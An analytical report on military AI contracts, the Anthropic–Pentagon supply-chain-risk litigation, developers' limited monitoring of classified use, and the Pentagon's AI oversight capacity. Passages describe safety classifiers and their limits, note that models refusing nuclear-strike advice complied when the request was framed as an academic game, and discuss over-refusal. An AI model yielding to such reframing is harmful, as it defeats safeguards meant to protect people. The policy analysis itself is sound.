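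The third sentence cites the directive, dated 25 January 2023, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This implies that AI may be used in such weapons once it passes these checks.

OpenAI answers that the contract's wording is only one of several protections. The company also controls the safety software around its models, has staff with security clearances working with the government, and provides the models only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. The Decoder objects that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. Jamming would make that a poor choice near the front in Ukraine, but a headquarters with a good connection could still use the model to pick targets for drones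 that need no link in flight.

Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, says the Pentagon never asked the company to change how its models behave. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes her summary of the department's position: "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want". But a Pentagon document that The Intercept (2026) obtained through a lawsuit calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", which makes her claim harder to accept. A Justice Department lawyer at first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the final agreement does not include it. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon at some point wanted a model that refused less.

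### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, and President Trump has ordered it to do so. OpenAI says a new policy would make no difference, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". When a user on X asked which words had that effect, Mulligan replied that the company "intended it to mean" the law in force when the parties signed.

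Howard and Versweyveld think the published text fails to achieve this. A contract that refers to "applicable law" normally means the law at the time someone acts. Parties can fix the law at the date of signing with a freezing clause, but the published text contains none. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld read the Supreme Court's decision to mean that this included statutes Congress passed later.

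They also rely on a 1911 case about a railway that had given free lifetime passes to a couple to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court let the railway stop honouring them. This case gives them less support because Congress had made the passes illegal, whereas critics of OpenAI's contract fear that the Pentagon will start to permit something it used to restrict. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows and keep that promise without breaking the law.

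Howard and Versweyveld's reading of the wording is more convincing. The clause on human control has no date, so it most naturally refers to whatever policy the Pentagon has at the time. The only date is in the sentence on testing, which they read as only a statement of fact. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody needed to write "25 January 2023" if the parties meant whichever version was current. That might preserve the 2023 testing rule, but it is a weak basis for tying the rest of the passage to the 2023 version.

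OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding "as in force on the date of signing" to the weapons clause. It amended the contract on 2 March, after public criticism, but the new language it published concerns domestic surveillance. The full contract may tie the weapons clause to the rules in force at signing, though OpenAI would have had good reason to publish that wording.

The dispute matters less for human approval than either side implies, because the 2023 directive doesn't require such approval. A contract that froze the current rules would protect the testing rules, and perhaps the rule on human judgment, from being loosened later. Without a freeze, even those protections depend on the department, which can "change its own policies whenever it wants", according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote.

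### What Anthropic refused, and what it allows

In his February statement, Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". His refusal has no exception for weapons that Pentagon policy permits, so it would keep Claude out of the farmland munition even if every senior official had approved the weapon. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* reports that Anthropic also privately turned down a proposal to keep its models in the cloud rather than in the weapon itself. The company apparently did not think that changing the model's location was enough to resolve its objection.

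The refusal still allows a great deal of military work. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. A week later, he wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions, on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, concern only broad areas of use.

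Anthropic's red lines permit targeting support. Forecast International cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the strikes on Iran, and judges that this did not breach those red lines. The captain who approves sixty targets in an hour could work from a list that Claude had ranked, because he is still in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's December 2025 help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, where the company wrote that its government exceptions left the ban on "the design or use of weapons" in place. Its public policy counts targeting as weapons work. Anthropic may have agreed to broader terms with the Pentagon than the page described, but it has not published any such terms.

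Software that attacks after fifteen seconds unless an officer stops it is harder to classify. The officer has an override, so the software doesn't take humans out of the loop "entirely", but no human selects the target. Amodei's definition could include or exclude such software.

The refusal on autonomous weapons is also temporary by design. Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, but his main objection to autonomous weapons is that today's models are unreliable. He adds that the weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". If the models became reliable and the guardrails existed, his stated reasons would no longer support the refusal. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, agrees about present models, writing that none "in its current form" should be considered for a fully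 autonomous lethal weapon.

Google's contract takes a third approach, stating that the company's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted in The Next Web. The clause includes "target selection", so it may cover the ranked list, which neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's refusal covers. However, "should not" reads as advice rather than a prohibition, and the contract doesn't define "appropriate". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own.

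| What the model does | OpenAI's clause | Google's clause | Anthropic's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks targets for a commander to approve | Allows it | Advises against it without "appropriate" oversight | Allows it |
| Attacks after fifteen seconds unless an officer stops it | Allows it if Pentagon policy does | Same advice | Unclear |
| Chooses a launcher in a field by itself | Allows it if Pentagon policy does | Same advice | Forbids it for now |

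The table compares only the wording. OpenAI's cloud rule might block the last use even though its clause does not.

Google has refused some military work. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing records seen by Bloomberg, reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. When Google revised its principles in 2025, it said it would consider whether a job needed custom research or could rely on widely available technology. That may explain why it would not build a swarm controller but would sell access to a general-purpose model. This distinction keeps Google's engineers from working on weapons but does much less to prevent its model from being used in them.

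None of these texts requires a person to examine each target. A company could require this in one sentence, such as "no strike may follow from the model's output until an officer has approved that target". It could also set a minimum time for the review. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that operators do not become rubber stamps. Five seconds might be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but not to discover that a military base had become a school.

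### The people behind the wording

Many of the people who shape and defend these promises used to work for the US government, which is now the developers' customer. Mulligan is a former Pentagon official. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025 whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

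Some technology executives also serve in the military. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise it on technology. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes Maven.

Former officials who have worked with Directive 3000.09 know that it does not require human approval, and can ask for a clause that does. They also know how the department makes decisions and whom to call when something goes wrong. Mulligan used such knowledge when she defended the contract, arguing that US law already constrains the worst outcomes and that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

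But the same people have reasons to accept vague wording. They may have to negotiate with the same officials again, and some will hope to return to government. The reserve officers could stay out of decisions about their own companies' contracts, but they would find it harder to avoid giving general advice that benefits their employers, such as telling the Army to adopt AI faster. None of this shows that a conflict of interest changed any particular clause.

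The critics also include insiders. Glover reports that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that words such as "unconstrained" are "designed to allow optionality for leadership". Brad Carson, a former Pentagon under secretary, endorsed the view that most of the published passage has no real effect. Carson also has an interest, since he heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works part-time at OpenAI, said the company was "not looking for loopholes", though he conceded that the details would matter.

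The text of the weapons clause is public and supports the critics, so readers don't have to take anyone's word for it. Other contracts remain secret. Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight contracts, and whether any company had received wording that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. Publishing the terms would do more to settle doubts about the negotiators than any assurance from people who have changed sides.

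### Staff who objected

In late February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter urging their leaders to refuse permission for mass domestic surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Forecast International). The letter's wording is open to interpretation, because an officer with fifteen seconds to stop an attack provides some oversight. Altman told his staff on 27 February that he intended to keep the guardrails Anthropic wanted, and announced OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon that night. OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons is consistent with what he told staff, but the contract's clause on them is much weaker.

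Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said she respected Altman and the team, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", Glover reports. Leo Gao, who stayed at OpenAI, publicly described most of the contract's wording around "all lawful use" as "window dressing".

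In April, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that the company could not otherwise guarantee that its technology would not be used in harmful ways, and The Next Web notes that Google cannot see what users do on isolated classified networks. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Google confirmed its deal the day after the letter. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, publicly complained that Google "can't veto usage", according to Axios.

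The 2018 petition had nearly seven times as many signatures and concerned a contract worth only a few million dollars. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so if Google had refused, it would have lost the work and the Pentagon would still have had a frontier model. The Decoder argues that the leading companies could have gained much more by refusing together. The employees who wrote the February letter had sought a joint refusal, but OpenAI signed within days.

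## Can a developer hold a government to its limits?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by excluding it from military work. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute, with different results. The litigation also showed that a developer can see and do little once its model is running on a classified network.

### From contract to ultimatum

Much of the history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth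 up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public policy. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For two years the Pentagon did not treat those prohibitions as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that an any-lawful-use clause replace all the restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording for three months. Amodei wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models fail and was not questioning the department's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

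Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The second threat implied that the government needed the same model that the first implied was too dangerous to use.

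Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

Michael's written justification, a four-page memo, is dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already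 told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. It needed two cases because Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

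In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The statute at issue covers adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Nothing showed that he had considered milder measures. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

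Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext, partly because they kept changing. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk of future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

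The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

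The 2018 statute in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that no bad motive is needed, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber". The judges also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic later got to respond and Hegseth still refused to change his mind.

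Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception. As Bot Mutiny reports, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But on the majority's reading, every frontier model carries the risk it described, because every developer shapes its model through training. Anthropic stood out because it stated its limits openly. A company that quietly trained its model to refuse certain orders would be more dangerous to the military, but the Pentagon would have less reason to suspect it.

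The courts disagree more directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three judges, including Henderson, had already described the refusal as the impetus. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. She noted that the Pentagon now says it would worry about Claude whatever the contract allowed, and inferred that accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic. That inference is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused.

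Her argument about the severity of the response is more convincing. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to ban military suppliers, even those that sell boots, from using it. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.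 There was no public sign of a decision at the start of December. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin's ruling still protected contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic and stopped other agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

### What a company can see on a classified network

Suppose a brigade breaks Anthropic's terms by connecting Claude to a group of drones, letting it choose launchers to target from the video, and sending the coordinates to the munitions without anyone approving the targets. Would Anthropic find out?

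A developer probably cannot hold a government to its limits, judging by the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot see the prompts that military users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company also cannot alter or shut down a model once it is in use. Lin called its usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit".

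A developer's limit on government use works if the government obeys it or somebody reports a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and the proof would probably be classified. Asking questions is also risky. Anthropic asked a contractor about one operation, and the question became part of the case for calling the company a security threat.

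OpenAI argues that its cloud hosting, safety software and cleared staff let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Whether cloud hosting helps depends on who runs the servers and who can read their logs. OpenAI does not explain in its published account how much classified traffic its staff can read.

The developer's safety software includes classifiers, programs that examine requests or answers and flag forbidden ones. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, ten of which break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 legitimate requests would produce about 1,009 alerts a day. Someone with a security clearance would have to read them all to find the nine real violations.

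A harder problem is that the forbidden part may happen somewhere the classifier doesn't monitor. "Rank these vehicles by threat" is the same request whether an officer then studies the list for an hour or a program sends the first five entries to drones. To distinguish the two cases, the classifier would need data from the software that receives the list.

Cleared engineers can fill some of that gap by asking the brigade what it does with the answers. But there are few of them, they see only what their access allows, and the government can withdraw their clearances. If an engineer discovered the drone arrangement, she could raise her objections with the officers responsible and tell cleared colleagues. The company might then end the contract but be unable to tell the public why.

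A developer's ability to withdraw service depends on the same technical details. A company that runs the servers can cut off access within minutes, while one that has handed over the model can only withhold the next version, and the old one will keep working. When better models arrive every few months, losing the next version would set the Pentagon back, but it would not stop an imminent strike.

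Developers can also train a model to refuse. This is the only safeguard that keeps working where nobody from the company is watching, since the refusal is part of the model. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Users can sometimes get around refusals. Models that had declined to advise on a nuclear strike took part once researchers called it an academic game. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so it could reject one that refused too much.

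### What NSPM-11 leaves

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a system the military depends on. It also directs the government to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although officials can grant waivers.

The first term has an obvious justification. An army would not buy artillery that the manufacturer could lock remotely, because a business dispute, a hacker or a careless employee could then disarm the army in battle. But the term also removes a company's strongest safeguards. The table shows what probably remains of each, though much depends on what officials count as degrading a system.

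| Means of enforcement | What it needs in order to work | What NSPM-11 probably leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | An obedient customer, or a leak | The text, but no technical means of enforcing it |
| Contract terms | Proof of a breach | A right to complain or sue; repeated attempts to enforce the terms might count against the company |
| Cloud-only deployment | Company control of the servers | Hosting, if the company cannot cut the military off |
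| Classifiers | Access to requests and answers | Alerts; blocking a request might count as degrading the system |
| Cleared engineers | Clearances and cooperation | Advice and objections |
| Training the model to refuse | A model that recognises forbidden uses | Refusals that the Pentagon knew about when it chose the model |
| Withdrawal of service | A switch, or a new version to withhold | Declining future work, but not stopping a system in use |

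Claude Gov already met the first term, because Anthropic had no way to switch it off. OpenAI, by contrast, says it controls the servers and the safety software. If so, it can presumably interrupt the service, which the memorandum forbids for systems the military depends on. The Pentagon could solve this by taking over the servers, but OpenAI would then lose the independent checking that it presents as its main advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI signed its contract more than three months before the memorandum, and neither side has published any change to this part of it.

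The second term is less severe than it looks, because a single refusal would not trigger it and waivers let officials keep a supplier they need. The government has already shown that it will make exceptions for a good enough model. In April, while its lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The government would probably be less willing to make exceptions for a company with a weaker model.

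The memorandum changes little for the brigade that connected Claude to its drones, because Anthropic could not have stopped the brigade before June either. It matters more for companies that had hoped to build a stronger check, because they now have to rely on persuading the Pentagon rather than on controlling the software.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The rhetoric has a serious democratic argument behind it, which is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove Amodei. If the suppliers of fuel, radios and software all attached their own conditions, a commander might have to check a dozen private policies before acting. Thayer (2026) made the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* at the America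 First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

But Thayer also accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, similarly told the appeals court that if Claude does not meet the government's needs, the government can simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The disagreement is therefore only about whether a company may sell to the military and keep conditions on how its product is used.

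Anthropic has the stronger argument. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two conditions for two years, and a limit that officials have agreed to does not take a decision away from them. When they no longer wanted the limit, they could end the contract, and Amodei had offered to help them do so. The Pentagon's best answer is that even if it stopped buying Claude directly, Claude would remain in products that contractors supply. The appeals court accepted this, saying Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules seem able to deal with subcontractors, and that nobody had explained why those rules would be inadequate here.

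The right to refuse also depends on what a refusal costs. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even with Hegseth's wider ban blocked, a smaller company might accept any terms to avoid being labeled a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what could earn them that label. CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in the case. But employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation.

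The argument for letting companies set limits gets weaker as they gain power. Anthropic's refusal was not a veto, because OpenAI signed within hours and the military still had a frontier model. If one developer were far ahead, or if all of them refused together, as some of their employees wanted, a few executives would in effect decide what the military could do. Many people would have welcomed that in February, but they might not if the executives had used the same power to demand a war or to keep the best model for themselves. Davidson and colleagues listed the leaders of AI projects among those most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, which is a good reason not to make them the main check on the government.

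Congress could set the limits instead, but no statute bans autonomous weapons, and Anthropic argued in the negotiations that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The company tried to fill the gap in the law with a usage policy, and the Pentagon tried to fill it with contracts that the public mostly cannot read.

Company usage policies and secret contracts are both poor substitutes for legislation. A company can change its policy whenever it likes, and the policy binds only its customers, so an army can avoid it by switching suppliers. A secret contract is worse in one respect, because neither voters nor most members of Congress can tell what the government has promised. Both also leave enforcement to a company that usually cannot see how the military uses its AI and that wants more contracts.

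A statute would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon, and Congress could give inspectors access to the classified networks that companies can't monitor. The pending defence bill would do part of this. Legislation would not guarantee strict limits, since Congress could permit the weapons that Anthropic refuses to support. Even then, Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for them, and elected representatives would have made the rule in public, so voters would know who was responsible.

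## Is capability outrunning the rules?

Even a strict law needs people to apply it, and AI models change much faster than Congress legislates. The age of a rule matters less than whether anyone can carry it out. A government is ready to govern a military AI system if it meets six conditions, each of which an inspector with the right clearance could check:

- The current rules cover the system.
- The office that applies them has enough staff.
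- Testers have tried the version now in use.
- The people who use it know where it fails.
- Reports of accidents and near misses reach other units.
- Somebody has the power to stop its deployment.

Suppose a developer replaces the model that ranks the brigade's 400 targets. The new version makes fewer mistakes overall, but different ones. The officer who had learned that the old model confused launchers with grain trucks does not know what the new one confuses. The brigade has lost some control over its targeting, even though the model improved and no rule changed.

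### Months for models, years for rules

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months.

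| Change | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 | Seven months, from April to November 2026 |
| The best score on Epoch's index rose by 14 points | About a year |
| The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 | Ten years and two months |
| States went from their first expert meetings to a non-binding text on autonomous weapons | Twelve years |

These intervals suggest a problem but do not prove there is one. The rule against attacking civilians is far older than any language model and still applies to the farmers around the launcher. Treaty talks have been slow mainly because powerful states disagree about what they want. Epoch's index measures general abilities, so a five-point rise does not show whether a model has become better at recognising launchers. The directive's main gap is that its scope excludes software that ranks targets but is not itself a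 weapon, and issuing a new edition every year would not close that gap unless the scope changed.

It is more useful to compare the time between versions with the time it takes to test one. If a new version arrives every eight weeks and testing takes ten, testers finish testing each version two weeks after the next one arrives. Even with a five-week test, the brigade would be using an untested model for five of every eight weeks, unless it kept the old version until the new one passed.

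### What the auditors found

The fullest public evidence on the Pentagon's readiness is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published on 14 October 2026. It examines Responsible AI, the department's effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. Pentagon leaders adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, set six broad tenets in 2021 and, in 2022, listed 64 tasks for carrying them out. The effort is separate from the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, so a failure in one does not imply a failure in the other. But Responsible AI also covers software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

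The audit took just over two years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. Some projects involved automatic target recognition or AI agents. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they thought the true total was higher. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common a problem is across the department.

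The findings about staff do not depend on that sample. The Responsible AI Division has had permission to employ ten people since 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the division was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while the department restructured it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 were still unfinished in April. The council in which the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they faced in those months.

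The survey answers are harder to interpret. Six respondents had identified risks in using their project in operations, which is a good sign if it means they had checked for risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Four reported a mismatch between their project's requirements and the tenets, but accounts of this finding differ. NPR reports that the requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched them. A team whose paperwork never mentions the tenets might still follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, which is weaker than a formal instruction.

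Two of the written answers in Bot Mutiny are relevant to target lists. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. A staff officer who wanted to know why a launcher had risen to third place on a classified list could run into both problems.

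GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the audit came out. Eight days is too short a delay to call neglect, but the Pentagon has had similar warnings before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. The DoD Inspector General later found that two documents defining the role of the Pentagon's central AI office were still drafts in June 2024.

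These findings show that the oversight office is weak, but they don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe. Auditors also work slowly. GAO published the results 14 months after respondents completed the survey in the summer of 2025. It updated its project descriptions to March 2026, but the survey answers predate Mythos and the Pentagon's current AI strategy.

### The push to adopt

In a strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the central AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told staff to eliminate "blockers", including problems with testing and certification. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

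Seven showcase projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project reports its deployment speed monthly, and later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A good measure of mission effects would count wrong strikes, but Hegseth left the choice of measures to the AI office. The public text sets no target for error rates or for how often reviewers should catch mistakes.

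Thirty days is enough for some tests. An army could run thousands of recorded images through a new model in an afternoon. Field trials against opponents who try to fool the model take much longer. Even if only 20 of the 378 known uses needed 3,000 realistic trials each, testers would have to run 2,000 trials a day to finish in 30 days.

The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive even the directive's testing rules, which the directive's own waivers do not cover. Hegseth could easily have excluded the directive from the board's authority but did not. There is no public sign that the board has tried to waive any part of it.

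Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for the board and also oversees the central AI office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Whoever holds his post also takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons. The AI office's Responsible AI Division has mixed duties too. Officials told GAO that its job was to assess AI rigorously while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". One official can do all this honestly, but doubts from three people in an understaffed division give him little reason to delay a model.

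Hegseth took a similar approach to drones on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants to combine buying weapons with using them, so that crews, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt equipment together. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. A 30 November memo that Vincent later obtained sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting limited operations.

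Quick adaptation is valuable when an enemy changes its jammers or hides its launchers under hay. But it also makes it harder to apply the directive's vague rule that substantial changes need new approval. If a front-line unit changed its drones' software every week, somebody would have to judge each time whether the change was substantial. The new command could improve oversight. Its planned career fields for robotics should produce better-trained users, and it could collect reports of near misses from every service. However, the mission statement that Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost but does not mention safety.

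Some supporters of faster adoption think the Pentagon is still too cautious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Pentagon often delays the wider use of AI, sometimes because of concerns about its military use that are based on a misunderstanding of the department's existing human oversight and accountability. Keeping an older model in use also carries risks. If last year's model misses rocket launchers that this year's would find, each month of delay may lead to more deaths in the town those launchers are shelling.

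That is a good reason to test quickly, but not to treat testing as an obstacle. The argument about existing safeguards also looks weaker after the audit, because seven of the ten posts meant to support the framework are empty. Meanwhile, Michael reported that GenAI.mil had grown from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That figure counts all users, whether or not they have any training.

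Michael also says AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The savings could be large, since Congress required about 1,400 Pentagon reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Fortune, 2026). Oversight staff could use the same tools to keep up. But if a model drafted the annual report on autonomous weapons and officials checked it in a hurry, legislators would be relying on AI-written text to judge how carefully the Pentagon uses AI.

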